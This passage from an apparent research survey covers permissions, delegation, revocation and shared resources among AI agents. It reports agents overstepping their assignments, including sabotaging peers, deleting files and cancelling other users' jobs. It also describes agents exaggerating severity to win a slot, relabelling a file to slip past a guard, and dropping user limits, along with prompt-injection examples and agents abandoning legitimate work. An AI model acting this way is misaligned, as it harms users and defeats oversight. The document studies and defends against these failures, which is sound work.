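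Sonnet 5.5 described sabotage as "a tempting shortcut" and rejected it because it would harm the other participant. About 88% of the refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% cited ownership or assignment, so these models might still act outside their assignment when they see no harm in it, as an agent does when it deletes worthless emails without being asked. Opus 5.5's results are harder to interpret because it may have recognised that it was in a test.

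Developers can train agents to avoid unneeded authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that this training reduced a small model's errors of this kind from 4.56% to 0.79%, but concludes that training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running software. That seems right for shared systems, where one agent that oversteps can ruin another's work.

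### A guard that checks assignments

In Kanchi's second simulation, two agents each handle one incident in a queue of security incidents, and each needs a shared escalation slot to resolve its incident before a deadline. Both have enough time if they take turns properly, so any missed deadline is avoidable. The agents' role lets them change either incident, so one agent can delay the other by lowering the severity of the other's incident or removing it from the queue.

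Kanchi tested two defences on the same three models, with 40 episodes per model for each condition. The first was a guard, software outside the model that checks proposed actions. It looked up which agent was responsible for the incident and refused any action by the other agent. The second was a smaller language model that received the proposed action and the list of assignments, then decided whether to allow the action.

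Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 episodes, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 of them. DeepSeek crossed in 24, and the other agent missed its deadline in 14 of those. GLM-5 crossed in only 3 and caused no missed deadlines. With either defence, no crossing succeeded. Missed deadlines fell to 0 with the guard and to at most 1 with the judging model.

The guard stopped every crossing because it blocked exactly what Kanchi counted as a crossing. The useful result is that it also prevented most of the harm. The agents found few other ways to obstruct each other, and both completed their work in all 40 guarded episodes, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without a defence. The guard also needed no model calls, while the judging model added 10 to 30 per episode.

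Narrow permissions can also limit the harm done by an agent that has been deceived. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) showed five small models documents with malicious instructions and recorded the action each model chose next. Hagverdiyev then replayed the same actions under different permissions, so that chance variation in the models' choices could not affect the comparison. Under broad permissions, 8.9% to 37.8% of the choices led to a harmful action, depending on the model. Under permissions fitted to the task, none did, because the system refused the harmful requests. Hagverdiyev wrote the correct permissions for each of the 128 scenarios by hand, which a company with thousands of tasks a day could not do.

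### Harm from within the assignment

In the incident queue, an agent can also raise the severity of its own incident. The slot goes to the most severe incident, even if another agent is already using the slot. An agent can therefore take the slot from another agent by exaggerating, without touching the other agent's incident. Both defences allow the false report because setting the severity of its own incident is part of the agent's assignment.

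This happened rarely. With the guard, GLM-5 exaggerated in 2 episodes and DeepSeek in 1. With the judging model, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2, and in one of these the other agent missed its deadline. Slack in the schedule usually let the other agent recover, but the same lie could do more damage on a busier queue. Kanchi also did not test agents that deliberately look for ways around the guard.

The judging model did not help because it judged each action by whose incident the action named. In a separate demonstration, it blocked an action that would have helped the other agent. A better check would be based on what an action does.

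### Authorising effects

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose that permissions describe effects instead of tools or resources. An effect is a consequence such as reading a file, disclosing a document to a particular person, or spending up to a certain amount. Before the work starts, the principal grants the set of effects *C* that the task may have. Each tool comes with a signed effect contract, which lists every effect that a given call could have. The guard allows a call *c* only if its listed effects, κ(*c*), all lie within *C*.

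Suppose a user asks an agent to send an expense summary to her manager, Alice, and one of the receipts contains the sentence "also copy finance-bob". An agent with general permission to send email could obey it. Under Wei and Xiong's scheme, the grant covers disclosing the summary to Alice. A message to Bob has a different effect, so the guard blocks it without having to determine whether the sentence was an attack.

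Considering effects also helps to decide what "least privilege" means when a task can be done in several ways. An agent could write the summary on the user's computer or send the receipts to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan still allow a disclosure that the first would avoid. Wei and Xiong therefore want agents to look for a plan that works within their existing permissions before asking for wider ones.

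Wei and Xiong prove that no effect outside *C* can occur if every contract is complete and every effect passes through a guard. This follows because any effect that occurs is in κ(*c*), and the guard has checked that κ(*c*) lies inside *C*. The first condition is hard to meet because an outside service may change what it does, or its operator may not know all the consequences. Wei and Xiong accept that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently, and they have not measured how the scheme works in practice.

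Even correct contracts do not solve the problem of the exaggerated incident. Suppose the contract for raising an incident's severity includes the effect of pushing another incident out of the slot. If the grant excludes this effect, the guard blocks both the agent that exaggerates and the honest agent reporting a real emergency, because their reports have the same effect on the other agent and differ only in whether they are true.

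A grant can also set conditions that must be met before an action goes ahead, such as an approved review. The company could require someone else to confirm the severity, following another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that two separate keys are safer than one. Kanchi's simulation contained a correct severity for each incident, so a guard could have checked the agent's rating against it. A real security team may not know the correct severity until the investigation is over. Kanchi considers it an open problem to find a trustworthy source for such facts other than the agent itself.

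### Can permissions follow the task?

The guard in the incident queue came close to enforcing least privilege for each task by refusing every action on an incident outside the agent's assignment. Kanchi argues that least privilege for each task is "not achievable at scale", because no organisation rewrites its access policies for every ticket. Kanchi distinguishes refusing an action from changing the access policy, but the agent is equally unable to act in either case. Part of the objection remains, because someone must keep the record of assignments correct. The record was simple and clear in the experiment, but in a company it may be out of date or in dispute.

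Coding products avoid much of this work by giving each task its own space. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a coding agent that runs each task in a separate cloud sandbox preloaded with the repository. GitHub lets its coding agent push changes only to branches (separate lines of work) that the agent created. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes similar limits. Nobody has to rewrite such a rule for each task, because "only your own branch" refers to a different branch every time. Kanchi explicitly excludes agents in tight sandboxes from the argument, so the claim about scale is too strong for this kind of coding work.

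A system can also work out an agent's permissions from the description of its task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to do this for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Limits based on the department removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk, compared with granting everything. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

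That figure includes permissions the agents needed, and in 23 of 100 test tasks the agent lacked at least one. Noyan had decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should have this problem and that the model's grants should be at least 90% precise. No setting met both standards. The permissions were also broad, such as reading a database. Both of Kanchi's release agents needed to manage pipelines, so a permission that broad would not have separated their access.

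Designers should therefore measure the harm from refusing too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Agents may also handle limits badly. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that some models run into access restrictions on their first step, while others are so cautious that they abandon legitimate work.

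A more basic limit of sandboxes is that some shared resources cannot be copied. For example, only one agent at a time can use the escalation slot, so two agents with urgent incidents cannot each have a private copy of it.

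## How authority passes from one agent to another

When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, it usually has to hand over some authority too. This is called delegation. The second agent may delegate in turn, creating a chain that leads from a person through several agents to a tool that sends money or deletes files. Even if the first agent's permissions fit its task exactly, the last agent in the chain may be able to do far more than the person intended.

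*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the damage to an agent that had full access to the file system, although the user's request had not authorised that access.

### How delegation goes wrong

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 article by Hardy. Suppose a payroll agent is allowed to read salaries but a scheduling agent isn't. If the scheduling agent asks for a list of salaries and the payroll agent sends it, each has done only what its own permissions allow, so checking the agents one at a time won't reveal the problem. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to becoming confused deputies, because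 developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

Authority can also grow along the chain. An agent that can choose the permissions of the agents it starts can give them permissions it lacks. It may also pass on more authority than a subtask needs. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe a common practice of giving the first agent one broad credential, which it passes unchanged to every subagent. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked subagent with the broad credential could take all 8,100, while one whose credential covered only its subtask could take 1.5 on average. The ratio means little because they chose the size of the environment. But with a shared credential, the possible damage grows as the company connects more systems to it, however small the subtask is.

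As Reid and colleagues describe, a subagent may also keep running unseen after the supervisor that started it has stopped. They recommend that shutting down a supervisor also shut down its subagents, that every subagent have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. The time limit and the cap limit the harm from a subagent that misses the shutdown signal.

### Attenuation, step by step

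Attenuation is the rule that authority can't grow when one agent delegates it to another. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that enforces this rule. An agent can delegate only if the new grant includes no purpose, type of data, operation or destination that the agent's own grant lacks, and allows fewer further delegations than the agent's own grant does.

Suppose a user asks agent A to organise a birthday dinner and grants it access to her calendar and 200 dollars until 18:00. A finds a free evening and delegates buying the cake to agent B.

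| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user grants A calendar access and $200 until 18:00 | The calendar and the money are hers to give | A holds the grant |
| A passes B $60 until 18:00, without calendar access | 60 is at most 200, the deadline is no later, and nothing is new | B has $60, and A has $140 left |
| B asks to pay $80 for a cake | 80 is more than 60 | The guard refuses |
| A passes B another $20 | 20 is at most 140 | B has $80, and A has $120 left |
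| B asks again at 17:00 | 80 is at most 80, and it is before 18:00 | The guard allows the payment |

The guard refuses B's first request even though the user allowed 200 dollars and A still has 140. B has to ask A, which can decide without consulting the user whether the cake is worth the extra money.

When agent A passes on part of its spending limit, the guard has to subtract that amount from A's limit or keep one running total for the whole task. Checking only that each grant is smaller than the one above it would allow overspending. If A had a limit of 200 dollars and could pass on 60 without a deduction, the two agents could spend 260 together. A could also give 60 dollars to each of four agents, for a total of 240, although each grant is smaller than A's own.

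### When the second agent has wide rights of its own

Now suppose B is a company's purchasing agent and may spend up to 5,000 dollars from the company's account. After the guard refuses the 80-dollar payment, B pays for the cake from that account. A guard that checks only B's own permissions allows this, because 80 is below 5,000. The 60-dollar grant was correct, but the guard didn't check it for this payment. B has become a confused deputy because it used its authority over the company's money to buy a cake for a stranger.

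The payment would have been legitimate if the company's office manager had ordered the cake. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) states that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. The guard therefore needs to check the grant of authority behind the request as well as the agent making it.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) allows an agent to do only what both the grant it received and its own role permit. B could therefore spend up to 60 dollars, the amount of its grant, even though its role permits 5,000. This works only if B makes the payment as part of the birthday task. If B can open a separate session under its own authority, the 60-dollar limit does not apply there. Siu and colleagues point out that the instruction behind an action is not explicitly recorded, so a defence has to infer it from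 the model's behaviour. It seems safer to start a fresh copy of B for each outside task, with that task's grant as its only credential.

### The record that the guard relies on

A guard that checks the grant also needs a reliable record of it. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), part of the POLIS research programme, tested what happens when agents can change that record. In each episode, a planning agent at the organisation Alpha holds a confidential file and needs a specialist. It may pass the file to a specialist at another organisation, Beta, only if someone approves the transfer or the file's rules allow the agent to sanitise it first.

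To make the forbidden route more tempting, Abdullah X lowered the value of doing the work inside Alpha from 10 points to 8, 5 and then 2. The Beta specialist was always worth 10 points and the approved route 9. Without any rule, violations rose from 0% of episodes when work inside Alpha was worth 10 points to 20.8% when it was worth 2.

The main experiment compared six sets of rules, with four models and 96 scenarios for each, which makes 384 episodes per set.

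| Rules | Episodes with a violation | Episodes finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt that also states the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that reads the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks provenance | 0 | 367 |

All 22 violations under the label-reading guard happened in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, made its label permissive. In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the current label blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. The guard allowed the transfer because the new label permitted it. The guard that checked provenance applied the file's original restriction, lifted it only for recognised events such as an approval, and allowed no violations in the same scenarios.

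The experiment shows that some models will use a loophole like this one without being asked to look for it. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while the two remaining models had none. Abdullah X built the loophole on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common such loopholes are.

No violations occurred with either the detailed prompt or the provenance guard. Agents given the prompt never attempted a forbidden action, while agents under the guard attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of these episodes, the agent then found a permitted way to finish, and in the other seven it did not finish.

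The prompt prevents violations only if the model follows it, so a company that switches models has to test the prompt again. The guard prevents them whatever the model attempts, as long as the record is correct and every action passes through the guard. Even so, zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

The agents given the detailed prompt and those under the label-reading guard had different information as well as different enforcement. The prompt told agents that relabelling a file does not lift its restrictions, while agents under the guard learned only which label it would check. The table therefore does not establish that prompts work better than guards that read labels.

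Only the planning agent used a model to make decisions. Once that agent chose a capable specialist, the software marked the task as complete. The study therefore tests whether an agent delegates properly, but not what the next agent does with the authority it receives.

### Limits that disappear in a handoff

Xu and colleagues tested chains in which every agent is a model. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for work but reserves certain actions for her approval. For example, an agent may have to draft a referral letter while a tool for faxing it is also available. There was no attacker, and nobody told the agents to overstep.

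A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate rose to 2.7% in teams with one level of supervisors and 19.8% in teams with three. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1% on average even when they had as many working agents as the largest hierarchy, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the rise. The hierarchies completed more tasks, though, at 97.1% compared with 86.1% for the networks.

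Supervisors restated the task for the agents below them and sometimes left out the limit the user had set. In more than 70% of these cases, the limit was lost at the first handoff. Deeper hierarchies did not lose the limit more often, but they gave more agents a chance to act without it.

The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, weakened or dropped the limit in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs, but rarely took a reserved action itself. Hierarchies in which Sol supervised agents running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol hierarchies and about 9% for all-Nano ones. Companies have a reason to mix the models because Nano is cheaper, and testing either model alone would not reveal the problem.

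Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In both, a separate agent turned the user's request into a policy for each tool. One defence checked every action against this original policy. The other passed the policy down the chain of agents, each of which could narrow it but not widen it.

The second defence is attenuation, in which each agent narrows the policy it passes to the next. It stopped every unauthorised action, but agents could not foresee what the next agent would need and narrowed the policy far too much. In the worst configuration, the guard blocked 54.5% of the required actions that agents attempted, and the largest drop in completed tasks was 36.3 percentage points. Checking against the original policy reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models but did not eliminate them, and it lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall. These figures assume a user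 who approves every request for confirmation, so completion could fall further if the user is busy or refuses.

Attenuation therefore stops agents from passing on too much authority, but it doesn't help them work out how much the task needs. In the birthday example, the guard can ensure that A gives B no more than 200 dollars, but A can't tell from the rule that the cake costs 80.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

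Muruaga's design leaves the narrowing to software outside the model. It describes an agent's scope as four sets: the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* that it may not take in one session. When the software combines two scopes, the result is

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

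When two scopes apply to an agent, it keeps only the permissions that appear in both, but it must follow every prohibition in either. Some prohibitions cover combinations of permissions, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read confidential documents and send email to outsiders can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

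Before each action, the software makes six checks and refuses the action if any of them fails.

| Check | What it requires when B wants to pay for the cake |
|---|---|
| Identity | B is a verified member of the chain |
| Scope | The payment is within B's permissions and budget, and completes no prohibited combination |
| Context | The request belongs to this task and is not a copy of an old one |
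| Approval | If the payment could do serious harm, someone has approved exactly this payment |
| Evidence | The log is available, so the software can record the payment |
| Intent | The payment fits the purpose declared at the start |

Each agent also inherits the budget already used by the agents above it. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, an agent can never reach a resource that its parent can't. An attacker who takes over B can therefore do no more damage than B's place in the chain allows. That damage can still be large, because an agent's scope can stay as wide as its parent's if nobody narrows it.

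Muruaga tested the scheme on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the software correctly allowed or refused the action in all of them, which confirms that it follows its own rules. The larger tests used public collections of attacks on agents with tools. In one of these tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. The scheme cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money to an attacker from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. It also cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

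Most of the remaining attacks used an action of the same type as the user's own task. In another collection, 60.4% of attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. Someone also has to write the list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data-theft attempts rose from 0% to 39.9%.

The protection makes agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks when the software refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person gave the approvals.

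### Taking authority back

The user may also cancel the dinner while the agents are working, say at 16:30. A confirms the cancellation, A's process ends, and the system withdraws A's credential. But B has already sent the order to the bakery, where it is waiting in a queue. The bakery's software may still accept the order and charge her.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why an agent may still have authority after its cancellation is confirmed, its process ends or its credential is withdrawn. The confirmation shows only that one program received the request. Tasks that the process started elsewhere may still be running, and other credentials that the agent derived from the withdrawn one may still work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them an action could still take effect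 after someone had cancelled the run.

Zhu and Wang propose stopping new authority at its source and placing a barrier at every service that could still carry out an old request. In the example, the bakery would refuse any order that relies on the cancelled grant. In a small test, a delayed action still took effect in two runs with only a cancellation and in one run that only ended the authority at its source. The action did not take effect in either of the two runs that also had a barrier. But the bakery has to cooperate. If it offers no way to block an order or find out what happened to it, Zhu and Wang's system reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success.

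Shutting down everything below A can stop too much, because B may also be working for a second user. *VERA* (2026) therefore withdraws one link in the chain and leaves an agent running if another valid chain of grants still supports it. Zhu and Wang add that B must switch explicitly to the other user's grant. Otherwise, B could keep using the first user's authority simply because it is still running.

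### What is old and what is missing

Most of these ideas are much older than language models. Macaroons, a kind of digital token from 2014, already let any holder add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. Tran-Truong and colleagues call least privilege and attenuation classical, and describe their own contribution as a map of which attacks such methods can stop. They consider the combination of several difficulties new. An agent reads data and instructions in the same language, so any document may take control of it. It may also misreport what kind of data it is sending, or resume a task after someone has cancelled it.

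Their experiments show that the older methods can block transfers that a simple list of permitted destinations would allow. When an agent tried to send data after its task had been cancelled, the list allowed all five attempts because the destination was still on it. DelegateGuard blocked all five because it also checked that every grant in the chain was still active.

In a test with longer conversations, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked tasks that leaked data from 38 to 9 out of 45. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a guard like this, which does not check the content of messages, cannot prevent such leaks. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret, so another layer has to inspect the content. The guard's protection also depends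 on the original grant. When they added one unnecessary outside address to the grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the guard worked as designed.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards for identity and access with eight requirements, such as authority traceable to a person, attenuation, and enforcement outside the model. The standards included macaroons and OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. No standard met all eight requirements, and none fully provided prompt revocation or a complete audit trail. The comparison relies on their own reading of the specifications, and they work for a company that sells a product in this area.

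The parts mostly exist, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them when one agent delegates to another. At each step, the new agent would need a credential that is narrower than the last, expires soon and is useless to anyone who steals it. Software outside the model would have to check that credential. A company can build this for its own agents, as they did in about 160 lines of code, but delegation between different companies' agents would first require the companies to agree on the credential's format.

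## Sharing resources without collisions

Two agents can both be authorized to change the same file and still ruin each other's work. Databases and operating systems face the same problem because they also run many programs on shared data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the methods that keep simultaneous work consistent.

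Two errors are common when agents share resources. In a stale read, an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it. For example, one agent reads the name of a function and writes code that calls it, while another agent renames the function. In a lost update, two agents load the same version of a file and edit different parts of it, and whichever saves last erases the other's changes. In a small test reported in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and they silently overwrote each other's changes in all 20 trials.

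Agents are especially prone to these errors because they may spend minutes reasoning between reading a file and changing it, and other agents can change the file several times in the meantime.

### Locks and leases

A lock gives one agent the sole right to change something until it releases the lock. Anthropic used a simple version when parallel copies of Claude wrote a compiler. To claim a task, a copy added a text file named after the task to a folder in the shared repository. If two copies claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick a different one. When a copy finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted the text file to release the lock. No agent handed out the tasks (InfoQ, 2026). The locks covered tasks rather than files, so edits still often conflicted, and Claude had to resolve the conflicts.

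Locks worked badly for Cursor, a company that makes coding software. Its twenty agents spent most of their time waiting and got about as much done as two or three. Some agents failed while holding a lock, and others changed the coordination file without taking one. Cursor later added that agents forgot to release locks and that more prompting didn't help. Software that took and released the locks for the agents could have prevented these mistakes, but not the waiting. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested locks of this kind on ten workloads in which agents often got in each other's way. Each agent locked whatever it read or changed and kept the locks until it finished. The agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they worked one after another.

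A lease is a lock that expires, in case the agent holding it crashes. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, recommends short leases on the parts of a program that several tasks depend on, with a visible record of who is editing and when they expect to finish. But a slow agent looks the same as a crashed one. If an agent works for 20 minutes on a 15-minute lease, another agent may take over the file, and the first will then save changes based on an old version. The system therefore has to check that the lease is still valid when the agent saves.

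### Checking for changes at the end

Optimistic concurrency control uses no locks. Every agent reads freely, and the system rejects an agent's edit if the data has changed since the agent read it. Cursor found this simpler and more robust than locks. But an agent whose edit is rejected may have to repeat minutes of work. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, agents restarted an average of 0.95 times per trial. They were slower than agents working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

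Agents often read far more than they need, so many changes to what they've read don't affect their plans. Lyu and colleagues therefore built a system that notifies an agent of changes and lets it decide which of its steps to redo. Agents using the system were 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn and were correct almost as often, but they used 1.15 times as many tokens. Agents without any concurrency control passed only 13% of trials. The method relies on the agents' judgement, though, and in 5% of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered. Each tool also needs a way to undo its effects.

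### Separate copies and merge queues

Developers often give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the copies later. Yang, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams of agents with separate copies and a check at the merge scored 63.3%. Teams without separate copies scored 55.5%, below the 57.2% scored by a single agent.

Hall points out that a clean merge shows only that Git could combine the files, so it would not reveal a problem like the renamed function. A merge queue reduces this risk by admitting changes one at a time and testing each together with those admitted before it. The tests catch the problem if one of them uses the renamed function. But they take time, so places in the queue can become scarce.

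Agents can collide even when no two of them write to the same thing. Lyu and colleagues recorded one such collision on a live group of servers. One agent had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of some software. Another had to set up a trial copy of one of these services. The second agent read the version number before the repair, and the first listed the services to repair before the trial copy existed. Both reported success, but the trial copy was running the faulty version. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial copy would have had the correct version. Giving each agent its own copy of the system doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can copy and merge a live system the way they can a folder of code.

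### A deadlock and how to remove it

Locks can also stop all work. Suppose Ruth's and Daniel's agents each need the invoice file and a shared test database.

| Time | Ruth's agent | Daniel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Locks the invoice file | Locks the test database |
| 10:05 | Asks for the database and waits | Asks for the file and waits |
| 10:30 | Still waiting | Still waiting |

This is a deadlock. Each agent holds what the other needs, and neither will release it before it has finished.

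Requesting resources in a fixed order prevents this. Suppose the file is number 1 and the database number 2, and an agent may only ask for a resource with a higher number than any it already holds. At 10:00 both agents ask for the file. Ruth's agent gets it, and Daniel's waits without holding anything. Ruth's agent then locks the database, finishes its tests and releases both, and Daniel's agent can start.

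The rule prevents deadlock among any number of agents. In a deadlock, each agent in a circle waits for a resource that the next one holds. Under the rule, an agent only waits for a resource numbered higher than any it holds, so the numbers would have to rise at every step around the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible.

But an agent has to know early what it will need. If Daniel's agent discovers halfway through its database work that it also needs the file, it must release the database and start again. Agents often plan as they go, so this can happen a lot. The system could instead wait for a deadlock and then cancel one agent's work, as databases do, but that agent may already have changed something outside the system that nobody can roll back. Deadlocks are also frequent when agents lock everything they read, with 0.81 per trial in Lyu and colleagues' tests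 of locks.

### When language models deadlock

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, which Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers* traces to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, nobody can eat. In the test, an agent could take either fork, put down what it held, or wait.

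When all five agents moved at the same time without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which led to deadlock here. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when 30 agents began a programming project together and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch. In another of its experiments, agents flooded a shared job queue with requests.

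Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one condition at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Change | Episodes with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Prompt to consider what the others will do | 5% |
| Prompt to vary when to take a fork | 0% |
| Prompt that fixes which fork to take first | 0% |
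| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

One round was not enough for the agents to respond to one another's plans before they moved. The prompt on fork order told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, so they could not all hold the fork on the same side. Of the three prompts that nearly or completely removed deadlocks, this one also led to the most meals. Agents that varied their timing ate less than half as often.

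Hasan and BusiReddyGari's results don't fully support their conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Under the same default protocol, when the agents took turns, Gemini never deadlocked, while Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60% of episodes, mostly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out. The researchers tested the messages and prompts only on Gemini, with 20 or 30 episodes per condition, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The experiment does show that a short instruction can remove most deadlocks for at least one model when no agent gains by ignoring it.

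### One coordinator or one agent per user

Agents that share a resource often work for people with different aims. One way to avoid conflict is to let a single agent, the coordinator, handle everyone's requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared coordinators with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents on the same team could message one another, except in "silent" teams. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, usually with 20 episodes per scenario. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

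The four environments were a computing budget, a queue of software changes before a release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders for meals or trips. The table compares coordinators with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible result, and the others give the percentage of successful cases.

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
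|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group orders | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The size of the gap depends partly on how Paliskara and colleagues chose their tasks. For example, they screened the clinic scenarios for ones that a coordinator could handle well, so that failures would point to poor coordination.

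### A budget that nobody manages

In the budget environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share a limited number of tokens overnight. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that would use 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs all start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget lasts a little over five hours, while almost every job needs fifteen. If nobody steps in, hardly any jobs finish. One researcher's jobs will provide evidence for a decision on Monday about launching a product, and another researcher says that Friday is fine for hers. A coordinator that reads both requests can pause the second researcher's jobs, while an agent that has read only one has to ask around first.

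Without messages, teams reached 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but many agents in large teams still took no action. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took at least one action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole decline.

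Some agents went too far in the other direction and killed or downsized other users' jobs without consent, which was possible because the software let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Another model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgements against those of people. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, presumably because somebody had to cut jobs to save the rest. A guard that protects each user's jobs would stop the interference, but it could lower the total score unless someone else had the authority to make cuts.

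Paliskara and colleagues gave that role to a team lead, an additional agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions, only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But this comparison favours the lead, because it was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to divide it equally, whereas the coordinator was only told to do its best for everyone.

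### Priorities in a merge queue

In the merge queue, four agents each had to repair a faulty change and merge it into a program before a release. In the hardest scenario, the changes needed 130 minutes on the only test machine, but only 105 were left. The best plan was to drop the least important change and merge the other three. Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of that plan's value and Sonnet 5 teams 55%, while both coordinators achieved 79%.

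Adding a lead without further guidance made things worse, at 38% and 44%. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority helped more. Without a lead, this raised Opus 5 to 97% but Sonnet 5 only to 67%. When the agents also had to drop the last change in the order, Sonnet 5 reached 95%, but Opus 5 reached only 83%. A lead that knew the order and announced at the start which change to drop brought both models to at least 95%. These tests had only four or five episodes per scenario, so the differences are uncertain. The results suggest that the teams mainly lacked a decision about what mattered most. The coordinators did not have the manager's order either, so they might have done better with it.

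### Talking less at the clinic

At the clinic, urgent patients call on a morning when the calendar is already full. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the displaced patient. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams range from 17 to 52 agents.

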